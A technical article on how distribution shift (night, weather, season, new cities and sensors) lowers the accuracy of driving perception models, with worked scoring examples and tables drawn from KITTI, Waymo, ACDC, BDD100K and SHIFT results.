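# Detecting distribution shift in driving datasets before deployment: which shifts harm perception models, and what checks without labels can show

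## What a check before deployment has to find out

The perception model of an automated vehicle is the software that finds and locates other road users, lanes and the road surface in data from cameras, radar and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Developers train the model on recordings in which people have marked the correct answers. The model learns regularities in those recordings, some of which don't hold elsewhere, such as the light of one season, the size of the cars in one country or the height of one camera mount. Distribution shift is a difference between the training recordings and the place of use in how often particular inputs, labels or pairings of the two occur.

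A team that wants to move a model to a new setting usually has the trained model, its labelled training recordings (the source set) and unlabelled recordings from the new city, season or vehicle (the target set). The team has to decide whether to deploy the model there, hold it back, or pay for labels first. A label-free check is any check the team runs on the target recordings without labelling them.

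The labels are missing because labeling by hand is slow. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, report that assigning a class to every pixel of one street image, with quality control, took more than 1.5 hours on average. For images of fog, darkness, rain and snow, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, needed 3.3 hours each, because annotators drafted the labels from the bad image and then corrected them using a photograph of the same spot in clear weather. At that rate, labeling a test set of 500 images, roughly what Sakaridis and colleagues reserve for each condition, would take 1,650 hours, while their camera, at 30 frames a second, took 108,000 pictures in an hour of driving.

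Rougher labels take less time. Annotators working for Cordts and colleagues drew coarse outlines in under seven minutes an image, and these agreed with the fine labels on 97% of the pixels they covered, though they are unreliable at object edges. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) say in *BDD100K* that drawing simple boxes on a large number of images is feasible, but that outlining individual objects is much harder. A company that can spend 1,650 hours on labelling once may not want to do so again for every city, season and sensor revision. *STELLAR* (2026), which trained detectors on more than 50 million driving examples, describes the cost of collecting and labelling driving data at massive scale as prohibitive.

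### What the models put out, and how the scores work

A detection model outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a true box well enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area or volume the two boxes share divided by the area or volume they cover together. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) trained LiDAR car detectors on five datasets, tested each detector on all five, and required an IoU above 0.7. It scored every detector both on full 3D boxes and in bird's-eye view, where only the outline on the ground matters.

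Whether IoU is measured from above or in 3D can decide whether a detection counts as correct. Suppose a car is 4.0 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high, and the predicted box is in the right place but slightly too big, at 4.6 by 1.8 by 1.7 m. From above, the IoU is 6.4/8.28, or 0.77, and the box passes. In 3D, the IoU is 9.6/14.08, or 0.68, and the box counts as both a false detection and a missed car.

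Average precision (AP) condenses hits and misses into one number per class. The calculation goes through the boxes from most to least confident and, at each correct box, records the share of boxes so far that are correct. AP is the average of these shares over all true objects, with a zero for every object that has no correct box. Benchmarks smooth the calculation in slightly different ways. For example, in a scene with three cars, a detector might produce four boxes, in this order of confidence: two good ones, one on a hedge, and the oversized one described earlier. The oversized box counts as correct in bird's-eye view, so the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and AP is 92 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. It doesn't count in 3D, so the shares are 1, 1 and 0, and AP is 67, even though the detector picked out the same three cars.

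Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the object classes, so it can stay the same even when AP changes for individual classes. If AP rises five points for cars and falls five points for cyclists, a two-class mAP does not change.

A segmentation model gives every pixel a class instead of drawing boxes. Its score for one class is again an IoU, which Cordts and colleagues write as TP/(TP + FP + FN). Over the whole test set, TP counts the pixels the model correctly gave the class, FP those it wrongly gave the class, and FN those of the class it missed. If 1,000 pixels show pedestrians and the model marks 900, of which 800 are right, the IoU is 800/(800 + 100 + 200), or 0.73. The mean over classes is mIoU. Cordts and colleagues warn that large nearby objects dominate the score because every pixel within a class counts equally. A model could miss distant pedestrians with little effect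 on its pedestrian score.

### The datasets

Much of the published evidence on driving shifts comes from a few public datasets. Wang and colleagues describe the first three datasets listed below.

- KITTI: in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, always in clear weather and daylight, with stereo cameras and a 64-beam LiDAR.
- nuScenes: Boston and Singapore, in varied weather and at varied hours, with a single 32-beam LiDAR on the roof and so a sparser picture of distant objects.
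- Lyft Level 5: Palo Alto, California, in clear daytime weather, with a roof LiDAR of 40 or 64 beams and two more on the bumper.
- Waymo Open: 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds from urban and suburban areas of the United States, with camera and LiDAR boxes, which Waymo and Google presented in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019).
- BDD100K: 100,000 videos of 40 seconds that American drivers uploaded, about half of them from night-time, with tags for weather, type of scene and time of day.
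- Cityscapes: 5,000 finely labelled camera images, and 20,000 coarsely labelled ones, from 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, with no heavy rain or snow.
- ACDC: 4,006 camera images from Switzerland, in nearly equal parts fog, night, rain and snow.
- The Indian Driving Dataset, or IDD: 10,004 camera images from 182 drives in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad, which Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2018), in *IDD*, collected to represent less orderly roads.

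### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for an input, say a camera image, and y for its correct label. The source set is a sample from a distribution p(x, y) and the target set a sample from q(x, y). Either joint distribution splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a documentation page for a software library that checks datasets, classifies the standard kinds of shift by which of these factors changes.

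Under covariate shift the inputs change, q(x) ≠ p(x), but the same input keeps the same correct label, q(y | x) = p(y | x). Using a model trained on Cityscapes on the foggy images in ACDC is close to this case, because a bus in fog is still a bus and both datasets use the same 19 classes. It isn't an exact match because parts of the ACDC images are so dark or blurred that nobody can tell from the image what they show. Annotators labelled many of those parts from the matching clear-weather photograph, so a model given only the ACDC image lacks the information to predict those labels reliably.

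Under label shift, the classes occur at different rates, q(y) ≠ p(y), but each class looks the same, q(x | y) = p(x | y). Varma and colleagues found a far higher proportion of motorcycles on Indian roads than in Cityscapes. According to DataEval, a model trained on the old proportions will predict the formerly common classes too often. The classes also look different in India, so this is not pure label shift. Vehicles there vary more in age and wear, and a motorcycle often carries several people.

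Concept shift means that the same input now has a different correct label, q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). For example, the flat ground beside an Indian road may be muddy and only partly fit to drive on. Varma and colleagues gave such ground a separate class from road to mark it as unsafe, but models trained on Cityscapes often label it road. Rewriting the labelling manual can also cause concept shift, even if the scenes themselves don't change.

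If only q(y | x) has changed and the images are distributed exactly as before, comparing unlabelled images cannot reveal the change, however many the team collects. To find it, the team has to compare the labelling instructions or label a few target images.

Moving a perception model to a new city combines several kinds of shift, because the street layout and the vehicles change together and the camera may change too. In *SHIFT*, Sun, Segu and colleagues built a simulated driving dataset in which they could set cloud, rain, fog, time of day, traffic density and camera orientation separately, which nobody can do in a real city.

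### Different, worse, and worse than what?

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) aim to detect a shift from as few examples as possible, characterise it, and offer some guidance on whether it is harmful. For a driving team, these aims become separate questions: do the target recordings differ from the source recordings, will the model do worse on them, and if so, where and why?

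Recordings from two cities nearly always differ in some way, so a statistical test that detects a difference gives the team little information about how its model will perform. Rabanser and colleagues point out that distributions shift constantly in practice and that many of the changes are benign. Without further assumptions, however, a shift can in theory do any amount of damage. Whether a particular shift is harmful depends on the model's error on the target set, which the team cannot compute directly without labels.

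Published research overrepresents harmful shifts. *WILDS* (2020), a widely used collection of real-world shifts from fields such as medical imaging and wildlife monitoring, includes only datasets on which standard models lost a lot of accuracy. Its compilers examined other real shifts that caused no large drop and left them out. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a reader who takes the collection as typical will overestimate the harm from an average shift.

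What the team should do next depends on where and why the model fails. If it misses pedestrians at night, the team can restrict the hours of operation or buy labels for night-time data. If a tilted camera is causing the failures, the team can straighten it.

"Worse" also needs a standard of comparison, and two are common. The drop from source is the model's score on the source set minus its score on the target set. The gap to a locally trained model is the score of a model trained on target data minus the score of the model under test, both measured on the target set.

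*WILDS* explains that the drop from source mixes the effect of the shift with a difference in how hard the two test sets are. In one of its examples, a model that finds heads of wheat is trained in Europe and tested in North America. Densely planted wheat is hard to count wherever the model was trained, so if the North American fields are denser, part of the drop would remain even for a model trained there. Driving images also vary in difficulty. When Cordts and colleagues tested one segmentation network on parts of their test set, it scored 3.8 points higher on images from the end of the year than on the whole set, which they suspect is due to the softer light of cloudy autumn days. Comparison with a local model removes this problem because both models are tested on the same images.

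The two measures can give very different results. The table shows two comparisons from Wang and colleagues, for unobstructed cars within 30 metres (their "easy" cases), and two from Yu and colleagues, who trained camera detectors on sets of 30,000 images each from different parts of BDD100K. Negative drops in the table are gains.

| Trained on → tested on | Score at home | Score on target | Local model on target | Drop from source | Gap to local model |
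|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes → Lyft, bird's-eye AP | 73.4 | 89.0 | 90.2 | −15.6 | 1.2 |
| nuScenes → Lyft, 3D AP | 38.1 | 38.2 | 87.3 | −0.1 | 49.1 |
| BDD100K daytime → other hours, AP | 30.6 | 23.6 | 25.3 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| BDD100K city → non-city, AP | 29.5 | 26.5 | 24.3 | 3.0 | −2.2 |

In bird's-eye view, the detector trained on nuScenes scored 15.6 points higher on Lyft than on nuScenes, but still 1.2 points below the detector trained on Lyft. Wang and colleagues attribute its modest nuScenes score to that dataset's sparse 32-beam LiDAR. Lyft's recordings also seem to be the easier test. The 3D result is more worrying, because the nuScenes detector scored 49.1 points below the Lyft-trained one on Lyft, even though its score was almost the same as on nuScenes. A team that looked only for a drop from the nuScenes score would have seen nothing wrong.

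The BDD100K rows are misleading in the other direction. The daytime model lost 7.0 points after dark, but a model trained on non-daytime images scored only 1.7 points higher there, so most of the loss seems to come from the difficulty of the images. Outside the city, the city-trained model beat the local one, probably because city streets offer more objects to learn from in the same number of images, though Yu and colleagues do not test this. A local model's score therefore depends on what its training data contains, and other models can exceed it.

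*WILDS* often compromises by training the comparison model on a mixture of source and target data. BDD100K allows this comparison too, because Yu and colleagues also trained a model on 30,000 images drawn at random from all conditions. That model scored 26.0 on the non-daytime images, 2.4 points above the daytime model, and 26.6 on the non-city images, 0.1 points above the city model.

Which measure a team should use depends on the decision it faces. If it has already accepted a certain score as good enough for the road, the target score itself matters, and the drop from source shows how misleading its home measurements are. The gap to a local model helps it decide whether local training data is worth buying. From the 3D figures above, a team could consistently conclude both that the nuScenes detector is no worse on Lyft than the one it already runs and that it would be foolish not to retrain.

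Both measures need target labels, but the gap needs more of them. Measuring the drop takes only enough labels to score one model. Measuring the gap takes enough to train a second model on target data, and for a fair comparison that training set should be as large as the source set. *WILDS* could not meet this condition for any of its ten datasets. A check without labels can at best estimate the target score, and from that the drop from source. It has no locally trained model to compare with, so in the nuScenes-to-Lyft case even a perfectly accurate estimate would not reveal the 49-point gap.

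## How much accuracy is lost to night, weather and the passing of time

Published results for camera models moved from clear daylight to bad weather include both the drop in accuracy from the source data and the gap to a model trained on the new conditions. Sakaridis and colleagues took segmentation networks trained only on Cityscapes, tested them on ACDC's fog, night, rain and snow images, and then trained the same designs on ACDC. The table shows the mIoU of two of these designs, DeepLabv2 and the newer HRNet, both from the late 2010s.

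| | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet trained on Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| HRNet trained on ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |
| Gap to local model | 36.3 | 44.7 | 32.9 | 41.2 |
| DeepLabv2 trained on Cityscapes | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 |
| DeepLabv2 trained on ACDC | 54.5 | 45.3 | 59.3 | 57.1 |
| Gap to local model | 21.0 | 15.2 | 14.8 | 16.9 |

HRNet trained on Cityscapes scores 80.4 on that dataset. Under the other conditions, its score fell least in rain, by 36 points, and most at night, by 60. Training HRNet on labeled ACDC images from these conditions recovered most of the loss, bringing it within 3 points of the Cityscapes score in rain and within 15 at night.

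A good score on the training dataset did not predict how much accuracy a network would lose in other conditions. When both networks had trained on Cityscapes, HRNet did worse than the older DeepLabv2 at night and in snow, although it was about 20 points better when both had trained on ACDC. Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that HRNet overfits Cityscapes, learning details peculiar to that dataset. When trained on both datasets together, HRNet scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so adding the bad-weather images did not reduce its accuracy in clear weather.

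Some of the loss comes from differences in camera and location rather than weather. ACDC was filmed on Swiss roads with a GoPro, a different camera from the one used for Cityscapes. As a control, Sakaridis and colleagues also labelled clear daytime images from the same routes. On these, DeepLabv2 scored 51.7 after training on Cityscapes and 62.5 after training on ACDC's clear images. The gap is 10.8 points in good weather and 17.3 over the four bad conditions together, so more than half of the apparent weather gap for this network may be due to the camera and the place. The Cityscapes-trained model scored 21.6 points lower at night than on the clear daytime images, 18.2 lower in fog, 11.5 lower in snow and 7.2 lower in rain. These differences may still partly reflect camera position, because the camera was in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather but behind it in fog, rain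 and snow.

The clear-weather score is a risky baseline, as results from box detectors show. A Faster R-CNN detector trained on Cityscapes had an AP (at an IoU threshold of 0.5) of 25.9 on ACDC's clear images, 14.4 at night, 19.7 in fog, 23.9 in rain and 29.2 in snow. The score was probably highest in snow because those images contain easier objects. Even there, the Cityscapes model was 12.7 points below the same detector trained on ACDC's snow images, which scored 41.9.

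ACDC also includes only stretches of video in which the condition was intense, so the losses will be too high for drizzle or thin mist. But it covers one condition at a time, while a real target set will also contain combinations such as rain at night. *BTSeg* (2023) describes a smaller test set, ACG, whose 922 images include such combinations.

### What vision foundation models have changed

The scores above are now mostly out of date. *Mamba as a Bridge* (2025) presents MFuser, a segmentation method that combines the vision foundation model DINOv2 with a model that links images to text. A vision foundation model is a large image model trained on a broad collection of pictures and then adapted to particular tasks. Trained on Cityscapes and tested on ACDC, MFuser reached 82.3 mIoU in fog, 78.6 in rain, 74.9 in snow and 57.9 at night.

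The Cityscapes-trained HRNet scored 38.4 in fog and 20.6 at night, so MFuser improved on it by about 44 and 37 points. In fog and rain, MFuser also scored higher than the HRNet trained on ACDC. These comparisons are rough because the HRNet and MFuser scores may come from different portions of ACDC. Comparing MFuser's own scores across conditions is more reliable because they come from one evaluation. It scored 17 points lower at night than in snow, its next-worst condition. Rein and SET, which build on DINOv2 without the image-text model, also did worst at night, scoring 55.9 and 57.3, compared with 70 or more in every other condition.

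The newer models lose much less accuracy than older ones, and most of the remaining loss is at night. They may have learned to handle fog in general, or their broad training data may simply have included foggy images. The difference matters little to a team whose target is fog, but it matters more to a team with an unusual camera or a rare condition.

Average rankings can hide the weakness at night, because a method could rise in the ranking without improving after dark. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods for models that must work on unseen datasets, credits foundation models with significant progress. However, its main comparison scores methods on Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary, another street-image dataset, without separating the results by weather or hour.

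### Night, dusk and glare

At night a camera receives little light. A longer exposure collects more but blurs moving objects, and amplifying the signal also amplifies the noise. Headlights and street lamps are often too bright for the sensor and leave white patches without detail.

Training on images from a given condition can't restore information that those images lack. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate copy of another network, DeepLabv3+, on each of ACDC's four conditions and tested it on that condition. The night model scored 54.4 IoU on traffic signs, while the other three scored between 71.7 and 75.9. It was also the weakest on buildings, vegetation and sky, which tend to be dark or poorly lit at night.

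Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tested how the number of night images in the training set affects detection at night. Xu trained YOLOv5s, a small and fast detector, on five sets of 40,000 BDD100K images each and tested each version only on night images. Because the sets were the same size, each added night image replaced a daytime one. The score is mAP@0.5, or mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

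| Night images among 40,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP@0.5 at night | 31.8 | 41.9 | 43.4 | 44.1 | 45.5 |

The first 5,000 night images recovered 10.1 of the 13.7 points that separate the all-daytime model from the evenly mixed one, and the next 15,000 recovered the other 3.6. Xu used a single random seed and 20 passes through the data, so a step as small as the one from 43.4 to 44.1 could be chance, though a jump of ten points is unlikely to be. The experiment has no daytime scores, so the drop from source can't be calculated. It also has no model trained only on night images, so the evenly mixed model is the closest available substitute for a local model.

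Xu also found a statistical difference between the day and night images. To avoid needing night labels, Xu used CycleGAN, a network that converts pictures from one style to another, to turn daytime training images into imitation night ones. This raised the all-daytime model's score from 31.8 to 37.9, less than half of the way to 45.5. When the training set included 20,000 real night images, adding the imitations raised the score by only 0.2 points. The imitations sometimes contain artefacts, such as green noise in the sky, which may limit their value.

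The 13.7-point gap is far larger than the 1.7 points that Yu and colleagues measured for a daytime detector on the same dataset. They used a different detector, and their target images included dawn and dusk as well as night, but these differences may not explain the whole discrepancy. On ACDC, Faster R-CNN had a gap of 13.5 points at night, which is close to Xu's result but includes the effect of a change of camera. A team therefore shouldn't rely on a published figure for the loss at night, even if the paper used the same dataset as the team.

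Glare is a separate problem that can occur in bright weather. A low sun or an oncoming headlight saturates part of the sensor, and light scattered inside the lens washes out the area around it. ACDC has no glare category, so its night score combines the effects of headlight glare and darkness.

### Fog, rain, snow and the sensors

Fog removes contrast with distance. In the usual physical model, a surface of clear-weather brightness J at distance d appears with brightness

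I = J·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd)),

where A is the brightness of the fog and β its density. The contrast between a pedestrian and the wall behind her shrinks by the factor e^(−βd). If a fog halves contrast at 50 metres, a quarter is left at 100 metres and an eighth at 150, where she also covers few pixels. The class scores fit this account. The DeepLabv3+ trained and tested in fog scored 53.5 on people, while its counterparts scored 67.4 at night, 70.8 in rain and 78.2 in snow.

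Rain affects both the scene and the optics. In the scene, it reduces contrast and makes the road reflective, so mirror images of lights and vehicles appear below the real ones. A drop on the lens or windscreen distorts and blurs one patch of the image until it runs off or a wiper removes it. More training data may help with wet roads, but cleaning is the better remedy for a dirty lens. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes an automatic cleaning system with heating elements for this purpose. The two effects can't be separated in ACDC because its rain images were taken from behind the windscreen.

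Snow on the ground hides kerbs and makes the road and the pavement the same colour. The DeepLabv3+ model trained and tested in snow scored 70.9 on pavements, while the models for the other conditions scored at least 75.9. On roads, the snow model scored 91.9, one to three points below the others. It could still be making large errors at the edge of the lane that barely lower this score, because most road pixels are close to the car and easy to classify.

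"Snow" is also a broad category. ACDC groups falling snow with snow cover, whereas Waymo distinguishes dustings, whiteouts, slush, ice and roadside snowbanks. Waymo has driven tens of thousands of miles in such conditions, but its account gives no accuracy figures, so it is more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating accuracy.

Rain and snow affect LiDAR differently from cameras. LiDAR measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return, and a raindrop or snowflake close to the sensor can reflect enough light to register as a point. Dense snowfall therefore produces clusters of points in empty air, which a detector may mistake for an object. Rain and snow also weaken the light that passes through, so distant cars return fewer points. Camera scores from ACDC don't measure how much accuracy a LiDAR detector loses, which could be far more or far less in the same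 storm.

### Whether simulated weather predicts the real loss

If the accuracy lost in artificial fog or rain predicted the loss in real weather, a team could estimate that loss by altering its labelled source images, without labelling any target images. Sun and colleagues trained models on clear daytime scenes in SHIFT, their simulated dataset, and tested them under other conditions.

| | Clear day | Partly cloudy | Overcast | Fog | Rain | Dawn or dusk | Night |
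|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, mIoU | 83.6 | 79.3 | 79.4 | 62.4 | 54.6 | 60.8 | 42.8 |
| Camera detection, mAP | 46.9 | 47.4 | 41.1 | 21.0 | 41.3 | 37.3 | 15.4 |

The accuracy one task loses to bad weather is a poor estimate of what another task will lose. Rain lowered the segmentation model's score by 29.0 points but the detector's by only 5.6. Fog lowered the detector's score more, by 25.9 points against 21.2, even though the detector started from a much lower score. One possible reason, which Sun and colleagues do not test, is that a wet road changes the appearance of a large share of the pixels but leaves nearby cars recognisable, while fog hides the distant objects that a detector has to find.

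SHIFT also has 600 sequences in which conditions change gradually, for example from day to night and back. Sun and colleagues used them to test a model that updates itself on unlabelled frames as it runs. The updates made the model more accurate at night but less accurate in daylight, and its daylight accuracy did not fully recover when the simulated daylight returned. A team that allows such updates has to retest the model under its original conditions.

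Sun and colleagues repeated the detection and segmentation tests on real BDD100K images and found a similar pattern of losses and the same ranking of methods. This supports the order of the simulated results, but not the size of the losses. The results for confidence, however, differed between simulation and reality. In simulated rain, the segmentation model's ordinary confidence scores were almost as misleading as at night, while in BDD100K's real rain they were no more misleading than on a clear day.

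A cheaper approach is to apply computed corruptions, such as blur, noise or imitation fog, to existing photographs. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) scored a range of Cityscapes-trained segmentation models on 15 corruptions at medium severity and on ACDC, then measured the correlation between the two sets of scores across models. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relation and 0 means none.

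| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line fit accounts for. By this measure, results in synthetic snow account for 75% of the differences between models in real snow, but results in synthetic fog account for only 12% in real fog. The standard fog corruption spreads a cloud texture over the whole picture regardless of distance, which probably explains part of the weak match. The poor result for night is also unsurprising, since the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. None of the 15 corruptions is rain, so the study has no such comparison for rain.

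The overall correlation across models supports using synthetic corruptions to choose between candidate models, especially for snow, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a model will lose in real conditions. The correlation would be perfect even if every model lost 10 points in synthetic snow and 40 in real snow. A team with one model and a minimum score to meet needs to know the size of the loss, so Agnihotri and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the correlation that researchers need not capture images of shifted conditions.

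Results from ACDC also suggest that training on synthetic fog does little to improve accuracy in real fog. A model trained on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds synthetic fog to the Cityscapes photographs, scored 45.6 in real fog, while the best of five networks trained on the original clear photographs scored 46.4. Another method, which used real foggy images from Zurich as well as synthetic fog, scored 51.2.

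### Season and elapsed years

A change of season alters the height of the sun, the foliage and people's clothing, often without any bad weather. The 3.8-point gain on late-year Cityscapes images directly measures a seasonal effect, but it comes from one network in a dataset without heavy snow, so it is a poor basis for estimating the effect of a northern winter. ACDC's snow scores don't solve this problem because they combine the effects of the season and falling snow.

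For a check before deployment, the bigger danger is that the target set is missing a season. Recordings from June contain no snow or low winter sun, so no test on them can reveal a loss that will occur in January. Even several years of local driving may not include rare weather. Waymo mentions a once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans, and uses simulation to prepare for such events.

Roads also change over the years, as electric scooters and new vehicle shapes appear, roadworks move lanes, and paint wears off. Worn paint is a covariate shift, because a faded lane line looks different but keeps the same label. A new type of vehicle may not fit any class in the old labels, and then the team has to change its labelling rules before it can count the errors.

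ACDC, BDD100K and SHIFT don't compare the same roads years apart, so they can't be used to measure how much accuracy is lost as time passes. Comparing an old dataset with a recent one doesn't help much, because the city, the camera and the labelling rules usually differ as well. A fair measurement would repeat one route with the same camera, in the same season and at the same hour, and label a sample from both years. ACDC matched routes by GPS, which shows that this pairing is practical. New types of object would have to be scored separately, because if scooters are one object in a hundred, missing all of them lowers the share of objects found by only one percentage point.

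The segmentation ranges below show how much less accurate a network is on ACDC when it was trained on Cityscapes instead of ACDC. They cover the four networks that Sakaridis and colleagues trained separately on each dataset (RefineNet, DeepLabv2, DeepLabv3+ and HRNet). The gaps also include the effect of the new camera. Recent methods based on foundation models should lose much less accuracy in fog, rain and snow.

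| Condition | Typical loss | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Night | Segmentation 15–45 points; detection from about 2 to 14 | Strong that night is the hardest condition, including for recent models; weak on the size for any one model |
| Dawn or dusk | 23 points in segmentation, 10 in detection, as drops from a clear day | Weak: simulation only |
| Fog | Segmentation 19–36 points; detection about 9 | Moderate: real images, but one dataset and only dense fog |
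| Rain | Segmentation 15–33 points; detection about 12 | Moderate: real images, but wet scene and wet windscreen mixed |
| Snow | Segmentation 17–41 points; detection about 13 | Moderate: real images, but falling and lying snow mixed |
| Glare, drops on the lens | No separate figure | Mechanism only |
| LiDAR in rain or snow | No figure from the camera tests | Mechanism only |
| Season without snow | A gain of 3.8 points in one test | Weak: one network, one dataset |
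| Elapsed years | No figure from ACDC, BDD100K or SHIFT | None from these datasets |

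## How much accuracy is lost in a new city or country

A new city can change what is on the street, while darkness and fog change how the street looks to a sensor. Wang and colleagues made an early measurement of the loss of accuracy in their cross-dataset tests, which used KITTI, nuScenes, Lyft, Waymo and Argoverse, a dataset from Miami and Pittsburgh. They tested two detectors from the late 2010s: PointRCNN, which works directly on individual laser points, and PIXOR, which first sorts the points into a grid of small cells. The table gives PointRCNN's 3D AP for unobstructed cars within 30 metres, at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

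| Trained on ↓, tested on → | KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 82.5 | 27.7 | 13.3 | 51.8 | 11.9 |
| Argoverse | 33.9 | 57.8 | 21.8 | 67.4 | 40.2 |
| nuScenes | 13.4 | 21.8 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 36.7 |
| Lyft | 39.4 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Waymo | 13.1 | 42.6 | 21.6 | 74.5 | 85.3 |

In every column, the local detector did best, and the others trailed it by at least 12 points. The largest gap was on Waymo, where the KITTI detector scored 11.9 and the local detector scored 85.3. The same two detectors scored 45.2 and 90.1 in bird's-eye view.

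The small size of KITTI's training set, 3,712 frames against 11,000 to 13,000 in the other four, does not seem to fully explain the result. The Waymo detector had more training data and did almost as badly in Germany, scoring 13.1 on KITTI against the local model's 82.5.

Detectors lose less accuracy when they move within the United States than when they move between countries. When a detector trained on Argoverse, Lyft or Waymo was tested on another of the three, it scored 2 to 6 points lower in bird's-eye view than a detector trained on the test dataset, and 12 to 45 points lower in 3D.

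The loss also depends on distance and on the detector. When Wang and colleagues included partly hidden cars and measured accuracy in bird's-eye view, the detector trained on Waymo scored 64% as high on KITTI cars as the model trained on KITTI within 30 metres, 45% as high between 30 and 50 metres, and 19% as high between 50 and 70. PIXOR did about as well as PointRCNN when both were trained and tested on KITTI. But after training on Waymo, PIXOR scored only 9.8 on KITTI's easy cars in bird's-eye view, while PointRCNN scored 51.9.

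The five datasets also differ in their LiDARs and labelling rules, so these scores don't isolate the effect of place.

### Why the boxes failed

Wang and colleagues considered several possible causes, including the number and arrangement of laser beams, the number of points that fall on each car, and the cars themselves. A car in Waymo has about ten times as many points as one in nuScenes. The average car in KITTI is 3.89 m long, 1.62 m wide and 1.53 m high, compared with 4.80 m, 2.11 m and 1.79 m in Waymo.

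To find out which differences mattered, they first separated cars that a detector had missed from cars that it had found but boxed badly. They tested detectors trained on each of the five datasets on KITTI, gradually lowering the IoU threshold. The scores of the detectors trained on the other four datasets rose immediately and levelled off below a threshold of about 0.4, where they roughly equalled the score of the KITTI detector. Most of their errors were therefore inaccurate boxes around cars they had found.

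Wang and colleagues tested how much wrong box sizes contribute to the loss. They gave each detection the true dimensions of the real car it overlapped, if the IoU was above 0.2, and left its position and rotation unchanged. This raised the KITTI-trained detector's 3D AP on Waymo from 11.9 to 77.1.

True dimensions also help a local detector, so the fair comparison is with a Waymo detector given the same help, which scored 86.2. The gap is then 9 points, down from 73. For the Waymo detector on KITTI, the gap fell from 69 points to 6, but for the Lyft detector on Waymo it fell only from 21 to 12. Box size therefore accounts for nearly all of the loss between KITTI and Waymo, but less than half of the loss from Lyft to Waymo. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that car size is the main obstacle holds best for moves between Germany and the United States.

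Size has such a large effect because a perfectly centred box can still fail if its dimensions are wrong. Suppose a detector places a box with the average Waymo dimensions exactly over the centre of an average KITTI car. From above, the car fills 6.3 of the box's 10.1 square metres, an IoU of 0.62. In 3D, it fills 9.6 of 18.1 cubic metres, an IoU of 0.53. Both are below the 0.7 threshold, so the box fails.

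The same calculation for KITTI and Lyft gives 0.70 in bird's-eye view and 0.62 in 3D. This fits the KITTI detector's results on Lyft, where it scored 8.5 points below the local model in bird's-eye view and 35.5 points below it in 3D. The Argoverse results fit less well. The average boxes would just pass in bird's-eye view, at 0.71, yet the KITTI detector scored 23 points below the local model, so something besides average size must also matter.

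The laser reaches only the sides of a car that face the sensor, so a detector has to infer the position of the far side from the cars in its training data. When Wang and colleagues ran the Waymo detector on KITTI, the predicted boxes were close in size to Waymo cars, with only a slight shift towards the smaller German cars.

An AP of 11.9 therefore doesn't mean that the detector missed nearly nine in ten cars. AP alone can't show whether a box that is 90 cm too long or too short is dangerous, because that depends on how much clearance the rest of the driving system leaves.

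### Correcting for car size

Wang and colleagues correct for differences in car size by changing the training data, a method they call statistical normalization. They first calculate how much the average height, width and length of cars differ between the source and target sets. Cars in Waymo are on average 26 cm taller, 49 cm wider and 91 cm longer than cars in KITTI. To adapt a detector from KITTI to Waymo, they add these differences to the box around every labelled car in KITTI and stretch the laser points inside to match. They then train the detector further on the altered recordings.

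The correction needs three numbers about the target cars but no labelled target recordings. In the main experiment, however, Wang and colleagues computed those numbers from the target labels. They also tried averages from German and American car sales. The table shows the KITTI detector's 3D AP on easy cars with the numbers from each source, and after further training on ten labelled LiDAR frames from the target set.

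| Tested on | Uncorrected | Sales averages | Averages from target labels | Ten labelled frames | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 27.7 | 32.8 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
| nuScenes | 13.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 38.1 |
| Lyft | 51.8 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 78.1 | 87.3 |
| Waymo | 11.9 | 22.8 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 85.3 |

With averages from the target labels, the correction raised AP on Waymo by 41.4 points, more than half of the gap to the local model. Wang and colleagues describe the results with sales figures as slightly worse. That is fair for Lyft, but on nuScenes the sales figures did marginally better, and on Waymo they raised AP by only 11 points. Car width may explain the Waymo result. American cars are 14 cm wider than German ones according to the sales figures, but the labelled boxes in Waymo are 49 cm wider than those in KITTI. Some of that difference may come from what annotators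 counted as a car and how they drew the boxes, which sales figures don't capture.

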